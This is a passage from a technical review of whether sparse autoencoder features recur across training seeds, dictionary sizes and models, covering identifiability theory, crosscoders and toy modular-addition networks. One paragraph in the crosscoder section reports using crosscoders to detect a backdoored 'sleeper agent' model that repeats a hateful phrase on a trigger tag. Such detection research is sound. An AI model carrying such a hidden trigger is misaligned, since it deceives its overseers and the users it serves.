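If an activation had two such codes, subtracting one from the other would give a combination of at most 2*m* directions that equals zero, which the condition rules out. The paper also reports a proof that a TopK SAE with exact sparsity and no reconstruction error has unique features, up to order and scale. Trained SAEs always have some reconstruction error, so the proof doesn't cover them.

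According to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), older dictionary-learning methods often find identifiable solutions in theory and in practice, but several design choices make this harder for SAEs. For example, most SAEs allow only positive strengths, so a property that varies in both directions around zero needs two nearly opposite dictionary elements. If they are exactly opposite, they cancel each other, so the spark is 2 and the condition above fails even for *m* = 1.

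### A theory of atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, assume that a network does have a definite set of features and work out what SAEs should then find. Their postulate is that the network's representation *f*(*x*) of any input *x* is a sum

$$f(x)=z_1(x)\,\mathbf{a}_1+z_2(x)\,\mathbf{a}_2+\dots+z_M(x)\,\mathbf{a}_M$$

The vectors **a**ᵢ are fixed directions, and the nonnegative strengths *z*ᵢ(*x*) are the atomic features. *M* can be much larger than the number of neurons, but at most *K* features are active on any input. The directions must also be distinct enough that no combination of up to 2*K* of them nearly cancels out. This stronger form of the spark condition makes it possible to recover the strengths from the representation.

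Their uniqueness theorem also requires rich inputs. For every set of *K* features, some inputs must activate exactly that set, and in enough different proportions that a few lower-dimensional subspaces can't contain them all. Any other dictionary that reproduces every representation exactly then falls into one of three groups:

- It has *M* directions, uses at most *K* at a time, and is the atomic dictionary in a different order.
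- It has fewer than *M* directions, but needs at least 2*K* of them for some inputs.
- It has *M* directions but needs more than *K* of them for some inputs, or it has more than *M* directions and still needs at least *K* for some inputs.

Combining features doesn't save much. For example, a single word for "tree beside a pavement" is efficient for someone who sees that scene every day, but describing a tree on its own then takes that word plus another that removes the pavement. Separate words for "tree" and "pavement" are better because either can be used alone.

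The richness condition is hard to satisfy because it requires combinations that would hardly ever occur in ordinary text. The theorem also does not prove that atomic features exist. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that such a strong conclusion could even be treated as evidence against the postulate, since real SAEs disagree so much.

#### The recovery principle

Their answer is that real dictionaries are smaller than *M*. Let *p*ᵢ be the share of inputs on which atom *i* is active, and number the atoms from the most to the least common. For a dictionary of size *m*, the tail *T*(*m*) is the total prevalence of the atoms that don't fit:

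$$T(m)=p_{m+1}+p_{m+2}+\dots+p_M$$

The recovery principle guarantees that the dictionary contains a close match for atom *i*, both in its direction and in when it is active, if

$$p_i\ge C\,T(m)$$

where *C* is a constant that doesn't depend on *m* or *M*. The SAE must use the right sparsity *K* and come within a constant factor of the lowest possible error. The data must also include enough inputs on which each atom is active without any given other one, since nothing could separate two features that always occur together.

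A dictionary that keeps the *m* most common atoms and drops the rest has an error at most proportional to *T*(*m*), so the error of a nearly optimal dictionary can't be much larger than that. Failing to represent an atom far more common than the whole tail would push the error above this limit, so every nearly optimal dictionary must contain that atom. Two such dictionaries must therefore share their most common features, whatever their seeds.

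The guarantee covers only a small part of a large dictionary. If prevalence falls with rank *i* as *i*^(−α), with α above 1, the number of guaranteed atoms grows with dictionary size *m* as *m*^(1−1/α). For α = 2, making the dictionary four times as large doubles the number of guaranteed atoms but halves their share of the dictionary. In simulations with known atoms, trained SAEs recovered many more than the theorem guarantees.

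### Testing the theory

Peng and colleagues tested these ideas on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on about 90 million vectors from each model, and matched decoder directions one to one with a cosine threshold of 0.7.

In the dictionaries with 4,096 features, 72.6 per cent of features for Google's Gemini embedding model and 69.4 per cent for a Nemotron model had a match in all five larger dictionaries. Matching features by activations instead of directions lowered the shares to 59.7 and 66.4 per cent. Common features were much more likely to persist than rare ones, except in the smallest dictionaries.

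SAE dictionaries with 16,384 features shared 26 to 59 per cent of their features when trained on different collections of text, some of which had no dataset in common. For principal components computed from the same collections, the figure was at most 15 per cent. That is a weak baseline, because a small change in the data can rotate components with nearly equal variance into one another. But each SAE run also used a different seed, so some of the missing matches may be due to the seed rather than the text.

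Peng and colleagues also retrained three of the Gemini dictionaries with one alternative seed each:

| Features in the dictionary | Matched under another seed | Matched in every larger dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 470 (91.8%) | 303 (59.2%) |
| 4,096 | 3,564 (87.0%) | 2,974 (72.6%) |
| 32,768 | 17,856 (54.5%) | 15,881 (48.5%) |

As the dictionary grows, a smaller share of its features recur across seeds, but the number that recur rises from 470 to 17,856. The share may fall partly because of how the dictionaries were trained. All those in the table trained for the same number of steps, so each feature in a larger dictionary got less training. The largest one also allowed 64 active features per text instead of 32.

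A feature that recurs across seeds also may not appear in larger dictionaries. In the smallest dictionary, at least 167 of the 512 features recurred under the other seed but were missing from at least one larger dictionary. Two small dictionaries can apparently learn the same combination of features, which a larger dictionary separates. A feature can therefore recur across seeds without being one of the network's basic units, if the network has any.

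#### Parents and children

Earlier work found that a general feature in a small SAE often splits into specific ones in a larger SAE. Based on the theory, Peng and colleagues make the surprising prediction that the general feature should return in an even larger SAE.

Peng and colleagues give an example with pets. Suppose the atomic features are "pet", "cat" and "dog", and every pet in the data is a cat or a dog. If the dictionary has room for one direction, it learns a mixture of all three. With room for two, it learns "pet + cat" and "pet + dog", which describe each animal with a single active feature, but no single feature is active for every pet. With room for three, it can learn "pet", "cat" and "dog" separately. They call the mixtures molecules.

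Features for the first letters of words followed this pattern. In the 512-feature Gemini dictionary, the feature for initial *a* was active on 96 per cent of test words that begin with *ab*. In the 2,048-feature dictionary it was active on only 24 per cent, and a separate feature covered most of the rest. In the 131,072-feature dictionary the figure was back to 95 per cent. The dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use as many active features as the largest, so the splitting may come mainly from too tight a limit on active features rather than from dictionary size. Across three sets of categories (word beginnings, places and living things), average recovery at every level of generality was highest in one of the two largest dictionaries.

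#### Predicted and permitted results

The theory predicts a core of features shared across sizes, seeds and training texts, with common features belonging to that core more often than rare ones. It also predicts that large dictionaries contain both general and specific features. The measurements agree with all of these predictions.

The theory doesn't predict that the core should contain 70 per cent of a 4,096-feature dictionary, because *C* is unknown and the guarantee is only a lower limit. A result of 30 per cent would also have fitted. The drop from 91.8 to 54.5 per cent across seeds is consistent with the theory too, since it places almost no constraints on features below the guaranteed core.

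Much of the evidence also fits the weaker claim that training learns common patterns more reliably than rare ones, which doesn't require a definite set of atoms. The return of lost general features is harder to explain with the weaker claim, so it is probably the most distinctive support for the theory. Peng and colleagues have not yet tested the theory on a language model's residual stream, where most of the seed experiments took place.

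### Larger dictionaries and longer training

Gerasimov and colleagues did vary dictionary size on residual streams. If small dictionaries were the main cause of disagreement, the share of unstable features should fall as the dictionary grows. It did in some cases only:

| Model and layer | Unstable, 16,384 features | Unstable, 32,768 features | Unstable, 65,536 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 21.9% | 16.1% | 8.8% |
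| GPT-2, layer 10 | 3.1% | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 6.2% | 9.6% | 46.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 7 | 4.2% | 2.7% | 2.1% |

The jump in Pythia could mean that the largest dictionary had more entries than there were features to find, or that it wasn't trained enough. These measurements can't distinguish between these explanations.

For layer 7 of GPT-2, longer training reduced the unstable share at first, but that share levelled off at about 8 per cent by 10 billion tokens, while the stable share kept rising slowly. This is evidence against unfinished training as the explanation, but local optima could still be the cause, because an SAE that reaches one may stay there however long it trains.

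Some earlier results suggest that SAEs settle in different local optima. Paulo and Belrose found clear features that one SAE had learned and another had missed. Brzozowski and Chung found that SAEs with the same starting weights ended up much closer together, but we would also expect this if many solutions were equally good, with no barrier between them.

### Unstable features in shared subspaces

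Some concepts may take up several dimensions rather than a single direction. For example, a model's vectors for the days of the year often form a circle, which takes up two dimensions. Three directions 120 degrees apart can reconstruct every point on a circle exactly, if two may be active at once. Turning all three by 60 degrees gives another set that works equally well. Each new direction has a cosine of 0.5 with the nearest old one, so at a threshold of 0.7 none of the features would match, even though both dictionaries describe the same circle. Gerasimov and colleagues cite a similar argument by Bhalla and colleagues (2026) that a concept with several dimensions can have many valid SAE bases.

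This explanation predicts that unmatched features still span the same space in different runs. To check, Gerasimov and colleagues compared the unstable features of 96 GPT-2 dictionaries. They first took equal numbers of stable and unstable features and measured the effective rank of each set, an estimate of how many dimensions its directions fill. The unstable features filled about 450 to 500 of the layer's 768 dimensions, and the stable ones about 620.

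The main directions of the unstable features in one run captured nearly as much of the unstable features in a second run as the second run's own main directions did. A simple classifier trained to recognise unstable features by their direction in one dictionary worked almost as well on another. Its F1 score was about 0.73 for features that had no match in any other run.

The unstable features therefore occupy a recurring but large region. A random subspace of 450 dimensions would contain 59 per cent of the squared length of an average vector in this layer, so part of any overlap is expected by chance. Circles and other small concepts would each fill only a few dimensions. The result could reflect many such concepts together, or just that a transformer's activations tend to vary more in some directions than in others.

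#### A synthetic test

To test whether a shared subspace can produce instability, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in unrestricted directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Each data point was the sum of eight features. TopK SAEs with different seeds recovered the 80 unrestricted features almost perfectly. The features in the plane had a reappearance rate of only about 0.25, although the subspaces that the SAEs learned for them were more alike than expected by chance. The pattern held for other sparsities and subspace sizes.

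Rotation within the plane can't be the whole explanation. If an SAE had learned 20 random directions in a plane, a feature from another run would almost always lie within 45 degrees of one of them and so pass the usual threshold of 0.7. The rate was 0.25, so many of the learned features probably had components outside the plane, unless this test used a stricter threshold.

The artificial data also contained true features that the SAEs recovered poorly. Gerasimov and colleagues selected data points on which only one unstable feature was active, subtracted the contribution of the well-recovered features, and clustered what was left. The cluster centres were much closer to the true features than the SAE's own directions were. The method required knowing how many features to look for, and putting the new directions into the SAE didn't improve reconstruction. Still, the result shows that features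 can exist and have a detectable effect on the data even when SAEs disagree about them.

Gerasimov and colleagues present the model as one possible mechanism and do not claim that it accounts for every unstable feature in a real network.

### Dictionary features as canonical units

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) question whether any SAE provides a canonical set of features, a unique and complete list of units that can't be divided further. By combining features from dictionaries of different sizes, they found that smaller dictionaries are incomplete. They also trained meta-SAEs, which are SAEs trained on the decoder directions of another SAE. Features from a large SAE were often combinations of features from a smaller one, so a larger dictionary is not necessarily closer to the basic units. They advise researchers either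 to look for canonical units in some other way or to choose the dictionary size that suits the task.

This seems to contradict Peng and colleagues, who decompose the features of small dictionaries into those of a large one. The pet example can reconcile the two results. The features "pet + cat" and "pet + dog" come from the larger of two small dictionaries, and a meta-SAE could still split them into "pet", "cat" and "dog". Peng and colleagues predict that such mixtures will disappear once the dictionary is large enough and allows enough active features. In their Gemini dictionaries, the median cosine between features for words beginning with *a* fell from 0.144 at 32,768 features to 0.008 at 131,072, as expected if the features no longer share a common part.

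Their largest dictionary may not contain indivisible units either. When they broke smaller features into parts, they assumed its features could stand in for indivisible units. They also didn't retrain it with another seed, and at the largest size they did retrain, nearly half of the features had no match.

### Where the explanations conflict

Most of these explanations can be true at once. A dictionary may be too small for all the features, settle in a local optimum, and divide a circular concept arbitrarily. The stable features would then be good candidates for atoms, and the unstable ones would be a mixture of rare atoms, combinations and arbitrary axes.

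The one real conflict is over features that share a few dimensions. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent. The postulate of Peng and colleagues rules out such dependence if two or more features can be active at once, so it excludes the synthetic data of Gerasimov and colleagues, in which 20 features lie in one plane. If real networks store many features like this, the uniqueness theorem doesn't apply to them.

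Peng and colleagues reply that features don't need to share a plane to produce circles and similar shapes. These shapes can arise from which features are active together, even if the features' directions are unrelated. They selected 12 features related to months and recovered the geometric structure of the calendar from their activation strengths alone. But they chose the features by looking through the results, and other sets might trace the calendar equally well.

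Retraining the largest dictionaries with several seeds would be a more direct test. If the atomic theory is right, more of the features that fail to match at a dictionary size of 32,768 should match as the dictionary grows, provided the sparsity and training are adequate. If seeds disagree because the choice of axes is arbitrary, larger dictionaries should still divide the same subspaces differently under each seed.

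## Finding shared dictionary features in different models

Researchers cannot use cosine similarity to match dictionary features across separately trained models. Some instead train a separate dictionary on each model and match features by which inputs activate them. This tends to understate how much the models share, because even two dictionaries trained on the same model differ. Others train one dictionary jointly on both models, which gives every feature a direction in each model. This removes the need for matching, but the training objective affects which features appear to be shared.

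### Separate dictionaries, matched by activations

In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models arrange their features in similar ways, even if many individual features differ. They ran the same text through two models and paired each SAE feature with the one in the other model whose activations correlated with it most. They then discarded pairs that were active mainly on punctuation, spaces or padding, pairs with no top-activating token in common, and pairs that shared a feature with another pair. This typically left about 20 per cent of the pairs.

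The remaining decoder directions form two tables with one row per pair. Lan and colleagues compared the tables with SVCCA and with representational similarity analysis (RSA), which checks whether features that are far apart in one model have partners that are far apart in the other. Between layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, the SVCCA score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for shuffled pairs. The RSA score was much lower, at 0.195, compared with about 0.0004 for shuffled pairs. Groups of features with related meanings often scored well too. For 24 features about emotions in two Pythia models, the SVCCA score was 0.83, compared with 0.15 for shuffled pairs.

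This is good evidence that the matched features have a similar arrangement in both models. It doesn't show how many features recur, because the filters had already removed most pairs. The correlations in the main Pythia and Gemma comparisons also came from only 22,500 to 30,000 tokens, a small sample for matching rare features.

Lan and colleagues ran two controls on Pythia-70M. In the first, they compared SAEs on the trained model with SAEs on a copy with random weights. Similarity was very low, and only about 1 per cent of pairs survived the filters. In the second, they compared SAEs on the same layer that differed only in their dictionary seed, and the average SVCCA score was 0.376. But they trained the SAEs for these controls on 100 million tokens, whereas the public Pythia SAEs in the main comparison were trained on about 8 billion. With the shorter training, only 2 to 4 per cent of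 pairs survived even between trained models, so the 1 per cent for random weights is less striking than it looks. On a one-layer model trained on children's stories, changing the dictionary seed gave a score of 0.94. These two seed baselines are so far apart that we can't tell how much of the gap between the Gemma models comes from their dictionaries.

#### Separating the dictionary from the model

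Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) addressed this question in *Towards Universality* by comparing Pythia-160M, a transformer, with Mamba-130M, which carries information forward in a running state instead of using attention heads. Both models were trained on the Pile and use the same tokenizer. The researchers trained an SAE with 24,576 features after every block of each model. For each Pythia feature, they recorded its highest correlation with any Mamba feature, at any depth, over a million tokens.

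They then repeated the search in two easier settings. In one, a Pythia model with a different seed, which changed its starting weights and data order, took Mamba's place. In the other, the model stayed the same and only the SAEs were new. The table gives the average best correlation:

| SAEs | Same Pythia, new SAEs | Pythia with a new model seed | Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty (main experiment) | 0.806 | 0.725 | 0.681 |
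| L1 penalty, twice as many features | 0.795 | 0.733 | 0.701 |
| TopK | 0.726 | 0.680 | 0.643 |

In the main experiment, retraining the SAEs alone lowers the average from a perfect 1 to 0.806. Retraining the model lowers it by a further 0.081, and changing the architecture by another 0.044. By this rough estimate, the dictionaries account for about 60 per cent of the total shortfall, and more than three quarters with TopK SAEs. The three effects may not be additive, and each comparison uses only one alternative model or set of SAEs. Still, most of the apparent difference between Pythia and Mamba seems to come from the dictionaries.

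Architecture also matters less than the direction of the search. Searching Pythia for matches to Mamba's features raises the average from 0.68 to 0.74. Wang and colleagues attribute this to Mamba having more features that are simple and therefore easier to match. The scores for the search from Pythia may be slightly inflated, because Mamba's 24 blocks offer twice as many candidates as Pythia's 12.

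Gurnee and colleagues found that only about 1 per cent of the neurons in Pythia-160M were universal across seeds. SAE features had an average correlation of 0.725 when the model seed changed, which suggests that many features do recur, but that each run mixes them differently among its neurons. Neurons also matched poorly across architectures, with an average best correlation of 0.291 between Pythia and Mamba.

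Wang and colleagues found that the matches with correlations near 1 were mostly very simple features, such as one that is active on a single token. Lan and colleagues cite earlier work in which SAEs found single-token features even in transformers with random weights. Some of the best matches may therefore reflect the text rather than anything the models learned. Wang and colleagues' chance baseline, a random SAE with the same size and sparsity, averaged below 0.2, but it can't rule this out. A Pythia model with random weights would be a stronger control.

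Low correlations are also hard to interpret. Most features with correlations below about 0.2 had no clear meaning. At intermediate correlations, two features often shared a theme but responded most strongly to different examples of it. One Pythia feature for kinds of intellectual work, such as hymns and treatises, had a correlation of only 0.355 with its best match, a Mamba feature for words related to books, videos and events. Because of such cases, Wang and colleagues could not identify any feature specific to one architecture.

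Correlations alone can't establish that two models share a mechanism, so the researchers also traced how Mamba continues a repeated phrase. To do this, they replaced chosen activations with those from an altered prompt. As in a transformer's induction circuit, Mamba combines information about neighbouring tokens and retrieves it when the phrase starts again, but it stores this information one position later than a transformer would.

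### Crosscoders

A crosscoder is an SAE that reads and reconstructs several sets of activations at once. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced it for comparing both layers and models. For two models A and B, let **x**ᴬ and **x**ᴮ be their activations on the same token. The encoder combines both into one strength for each feature:

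$$f_i=\max\left(0,\;\mathbf{e}_i^A\cdot\mathbf{x}^A+\mathbf{e}_i^B\cdot\mathbf{x}^B+c_i\right)$$

Two decoders then use the same strengths to reconstruct each model's activations:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}}^A=\mathbf{b}^A+\sum_i f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i^A,\qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}}^B=\mathbf{b}^B+\sum_i f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i^B$$

Training minimises the two reconstruction errors plus a penalty on active features:

$$\mathcal{L}=\|\mathbf{x}^A-\hat{\mathbf{x}}^A\|^2+\|\mathbf{x}^B-\hat{\mathbf{x}}^B\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i\left(\|\mathbf{d}_i^A\|+\|\mathbf{d}_i^B\|\right)$$

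The directions **d**ᵢᴬ and **d**ᵢᴮ can be completely different, so the models need not share coordinates. To classify a feature, researchers compare the lengths of its two directions:

$$\rho_i=\frac{\|\mathbf{d}_i^B\|}{\|\mathbf{d}_i^A\|+\|\mathbf{d}_i^B\|}$$

A feature with ρᵢ near 0.5 contributes about equally to both models and counts as shared. One with ρᵢ near 0 is exclusive to A, and one near 1 is exclusive to B.

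The penalty produces exclusive features because it adds the two lengths instead of treating both directions as one long vector. Suppose a feature has length 1 in model A. Giving it a direction of length 0.1 in model B raises the summed length from 1 to 1.1, but the length of the combined vector only to about 1.005. Adding the lengths therefore pushes small contributions to zero.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The values of ρ formed three clear groups. Each model had between 4,000 and 5,000 exclusive features, so about 99 per cent of the features were shared. For nearly all the shared features, the two directions were closely aligned. A few thousand had low or even negative alignment, and Lindsey and colleagues suspect that finetuning gave these existing concepts new uses. The directions can be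 compared this way only because finetuning starts from the base model's coordinates.

Another crosscoder covered ten layers in each of three models of different sizes. All three models tended to share features in the early and late layers. In the middle layers, the two larger models shared features that were largely separate from those of the smallest. Lindsey and colleagues described all these results as preliminary, and most of the exclusive features in the Claude comparison had no obvious meaning.

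### Shared features that look exclusive

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) identifies two ways the penalty can cause a shared feature to be misclassified. In the first, which the paper calls "complete shrinkage", a feature is strong in the chat model and weak in the base model, and the penalty can reduce its base direction to zero. Suppose a feature should contribute 1 to the chat model and 0.15 to the base model, and λ is 0.4. Minimising the squared error plus the penalty shortens each contribution by λ/2, or 0.2, down to a minimum of zero. The crosscoder therefore learns contributions of 0.8 and 0, and the feature looks exclusive to the chat model.

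The second, latent decoupling, can affect features that are equally strong in both models. A single shared feature with length 1 in each model has a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2 when its strength is 1. Two exclusive features, one for each model, that are active on the same inputs have the same total penalty and give the same reconstruction, so the objective is the same in both cases, although the pair takes up an extra place in the dictionary.

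To detect these errors, the paper takes each feature that seems exclusive to the chat model and measures how much it would help explain the base model's activity, relative to the chat model's. It calculates this ratio once for what the crosscoder failed to reconstruct, which reveals shrinkage, and once for what it did reconstruct, which reveals decoupling. A feature counts as truly specific to the chat model if the first ratio is below 0.2 and the second is below 0.5. Most of the apparently exclusive features from a crosscoder with an L1 penalty failed this test.

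The paper addresses this by replacing the penalty with BatchTopK, which limits the total number of active features in a batch of inputs. This removes the pressure to shrink weak directions. It also favours one shared feature over two duplicates, because duplicates count twice towards the limit. The BatchTopK crosscoder found fewer apparently exclusive features than the L1 version, but most of them passed the test, and it found more truly exclusive features at every threshold.

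In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found a different problem with exclusive features, which were active about ten times as often as shared ones and often responded to unrelated things. They reproduced this with artificial data whose true features they knew. It happened when the dictionary had room for 1,024 features and the data had 700, but not when the dictionary had room for many more than it needed.

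Their explanation is that a shared feature reduces the error in two models, while an exclusive feature reduces it in only one. When the number of features is limited, an exclusive feature has to be active more often to reduce the loss as much, so it tends to combine several concepts. They corrected for this by reserving about 10,000 of 250,000 features as shared, with identical directions in both models and only 10 to 20 per cent of the usual penalty. These features accounted for much of the activity common to both models, and the exclusive features became active less often and easier to interpret.

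They then compared an ordinary assistant with a "sleeper agent", a model trained to repeat a hateful phrase when it sees a particular tag. About 90 per cent of the exclusive features related to this behaviour. This test is convincing because the researchers knew what the difference should be. Oddly, the two models in each comparison always had nearly the same number of exclusive features, a pattern that did not appear with the artificial data.

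### Universal sparse autoencoders and apparent sharing

Joint training can also make models look more alike than they are. In a crosscoder, each feature has one strength computed from both models' activations. Suppose model A has a feature for snow, while model B has only a broader one for winter scenes. A's snow feature helps to predict B's activations, so the crosscoder can learn a "snow" feature with a long direction in both models, even though B has no such feature.

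*fmxcoders* reports a similar problem in crosscoders that span several layers of one model. A feature's decoder directions had similar lengths across the layers, but on average only one or two layers determined when the feature was active. Long decoder directions are therefore weak evidence that models share a feature, unless the feature can also be detected in each model separately.

Universal sparse autoencoders make this possible by giving each model its own encoder. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, train them on activations *A*⁽¹⁾ to *A*⁽ᴹ⁾ from *M* models. Each training step picks one model *i* at random and encodes its activations into a sparse code *Z*. It then uses that code to reconstruct the activations of every model *j*:

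$$Z=\operatorname{TopK}\!\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{(i)}\big(A^{(i)}-b^{(i)}\big)\right),\qquad \mathcal{L}=\sum_{j=1}^{M}\left\|A^{(j)}-Z D^{(j)}\right\|_F$$

The step updates only the encoder and dictionary of model *i*. Over many steps, each feature number comes to represent the same thing in every model, because each model's code has to work for all the others.

Thasarathan and colleagues trained a shared sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 6,144 features on the last layers of three vision models: DINOv2, SigLIP and a ViT classifier. A code from any one model could partly reconstruct the activations of the other two. However, reconstruction scores can come from a few dominant directions. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* found that an ordinary SAE on Qwen-2.5-7B could explain 99.96 per cent of the total variance while leaving a third of the variance outside the main direction unexplained.

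Two further measures describe individual features. Firing entropy is 1 if a feature is active equally often in all three models and 0 if it is active in only one. It is log 2/log 3, or about 0.63, if the feature is active equally often in two models and never in the third. The scores peaked at 1, with over 1,000 features, and again near 0.6, so many features seem to belong mainly to two of the models. But a feature could score 1 while being active on different images in each model. The co-firing proportion therefore measures how often a feature active in one model is also active in the others on the same part of the image. It was between 50 and 80 per cent for roughly the 100 most important features, and fell gradually for less important ones.

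Features that were active together more often also contributed more to reconstruction, with a correlation of 0.63. Part of this correlation probably arises simply because features that are active more often have more chances to coincide across models and contribute more on average.

Thasarathan and colleagues also matched the universal dictionary with ordinary SAEs trained on each model. Only 23 per cent of features for SigLIP, 26 per cent for DINOv2 and 38 per cent for ViT had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with their match. They suggest that joint training finds concepts that may not emerge when each model has its own SAE. But ordinary SAEs trained on the same model with different seeds also disagree, including those on DINOv2. Comparing two such SAEs on each model would show how many of the missing matches are due to joint training. Thasarathan and colleagues acknowledge that their objective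 favours concepts that all the models represent well, but it still found some features specific to one model, such as DINOv2 features for converging lines and tilted views.

### Models that differ only in seed

Among these studies, only Wang and colleagues compared language models that differed just in seed, and they used a separate dictionary for each model. The joint dictionaries covered finetuned models, models of different sizes, and vision models with different training. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) uses crosscoders to follow features through successive snapshots of a single training run, rather than to compare independent runs.

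A seed-only comparison would also give the other results a baseline. Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, compared an ordinary five-layer model with a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. They used both corrections, BatchTopK and designated shared features, and the crosscoder explained about 87 per cent of the variance. The mixture-of-experts model had significantly fewer unique features. To tell how much of this difference is due to architecture, we would need to know how many unique features the same method finds in two ordinary models with different seeds.

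Crosscoders would need one change to work on such a pair. The designated features can't meaningfully be forced to have identical directions, because the models use different coordinates, but they could share only the lengths of their directions, an option Mishra-Sharma and colleagues also mention. A useful control would be to train the crosscoder on one model's activations and a rotated copy of them. Every feature would then be shared by construction, so any that looked exclusive would be artefacts. Pairing a trained model with one that has random weights would test for the opposite error, since it would measure how much sharing appears when one model has learned nothing.

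## Small networks whose algorithms are known

Nobody has a full list of the features that training could have produced in a large model, so a failed match is hard to interpret. A few tasks are simple enough that researchers can work out both what a network does and what it could have done instead. On these tasks, two runs can share no features and still use the same kind of algorithm.

### Adding numbers modulo 113

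Addition modulo 113 keeps only the remainder after division by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to do this addition, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It eventually added nearly all the other pairs correctly, so it had not just memorised the training pairs.

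They found that the network treats numbers as angles. At frequency *k*, the number *a* becomes the angle *w*ₖ*a*, where *w*ₖ = 2π*k*/113, so counting from 0 up to 113 goes round the circle *k* times. Frequencies *k* and 113 − *k* are equivalent, which leaves 56 different ones. The calculation has four steps:

1. The embedding, which turns each number into a vector, represents *a* and *b* by their cosines and sines at a few frequencies.
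2. The attention and MLP layers combine these into the cosine and sine of the sum:

$$\cos w_k(a+b)=\cos w_ka\,\cos w_kb-\sin w_ka\,\sin w_kb$$
$$\sin w_k(a+b)=\sin w_ka\,\cos w_kb+\cos w_ka\,\sin w_kb$$

3. For every candidate answer *c*, the output weights multiply the first of these results by the cosine of *w*ₖ*c* and the second by its sine. The two products add up to the cosine of *w*ₖ(*a* + *b* − *c*).

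4. The network adds these cosines over its frequencies and chooses the *c* with the highest total.

Each cosine is 1 for the correct answer and lower for all others, but a single frequency separates the answers poorly. At *k* = 14, an answer off by 8 still scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 is 112, one short of the 113 that make a full turn. The trained network used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the correct answer would score 5 and the best wrong answer only about 2.6.

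A weighted sum of these cosines explained 95 per cent of the variance in the network's output scores. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it.

### What intersection finds

Suppose every run picks five of the 56 frequencies at random. The average number that two runs share, and the probability that they share none, are

$$\frac{5\times5}{56}\approx0.45,\qquad \binom{51}{5}\Big/\binom{56}{5}\approx0.61$$

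Three runs would have only 0.04 frequencies in common on average, so the strict intersection is usually empty after a few runs. Yet every run uses the same kind of algorithm and depends on the frequencies that the intersection discards. The union is more informative here, because ten runs would use about 34 different frequencies in total, which suggests that any frequency would work.

Every frequency should be equally likely if neither the random starting weights nor the random choice of training pairs favours particular numbers. Multiplying all the numbers by a constant such as 3 turns each correct sum modulo 113 into another correct sum, and turns frequency *k* into frequency 3*k*. Because 113 is prime, some constant turns any frequency into any other. One fixed set of training pairs could still favour some frequencies by chance.

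The published runs are consistent with this. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained four more transformers of the same design:

| Run | Frequencies |
|---|---|
| Nanda and colleagues | 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 |
| Chughtai and colleagues, seed 1 | 16, 30, 56 |
| Seed 2 | 43, 49, 52, 53 |
| Seed 3 | 19, 25, 33, 56 |
| Seed 4 | 11, 12, 18 |

The ten pairs of runs contain two shared frequencies, 52 and 56, compared with about 2.6 expected if frequencies were selected uniformly at random. Chughtai and colleagues also trained four MLPs, networks without attention, which used 10 to 15 frequencies each. The six pairs of MLPs contain 14 shared frequencies, compared with about 16 expected, and no frequency appears in all four MLPs.

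However, frequencies within a run are not independent. In one of the MLPs, the first five frequencies to appear were 7, 22, 25, 24 and 36, and the last five were their doubles: 14, 44, 50, 48 and 41 (72 is equivalent to 41). This is probably because applying max(0, ·) to a wave adds a component at twice its frequency. The figure of 61 per cent depends on independence within a run, but the average overlap of 0.45 does not.

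*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) offers an explanation of how a neuron gets its frequency. In the paper's simplified model of training, the frequencies in a neuron develop separately and their ranking never changes, so the starting weights determine which one becomes dominant.

### Strong and weak universality

Chughtai and colleagues used tasks like this one to test the universality hypothesis. Under strong universality, all models trained in similar ways develop the same features and circuits. Under weak universality, models share underlying principles, but each implements them with a somewhat arbitrary choice of features and circuits. Chughtai and colleagues also counted differences in the order of learning as evidence against the strong form, although their definition doesn't mention order.

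They trained networks to combine the elements of seven groups. A group is a set of operations in which doing one and then another always has the same effect as a single operation in the set. The numbers modulo 113 form a group under addition. The 120 ways of reordering five objects form another group, known as S₅. A representation of a group assigns a matrix ρ(*a*) to every element *a* so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the elements. Every finite group has a limited number of irreducible representations, from which all the others can be built. For addition modulo 113, these are a trivial representation, which assigns 1 to every element, and 56 representations made of 2 × 2 rotation matrices, one for each frequency.

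According to their account, the embeddings store ρ(*a*) and ρ(*b*), the hidden layer multiplies them to get ρ(*ab*), and the score for each candidate *c* is

$$\operatorname{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c^{-1})\big)=\operatorname{tr}\rho(abc^{-1})$$

The trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, is largest when *c* = *ab*. For a rotation matrix, the trace equals 2 cos *w*ₖ(*a* + *b* − *c*), so Nanda and colleagues' algorithm is a special case.

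Chughtai and colleagues reported that every network used this algorithm, but that seeds differed in which representations they used and how many. They took this as compelling evidence for weak universality and against strong universality. Their published lists also make it possible to calculate the strict intersection for each task:

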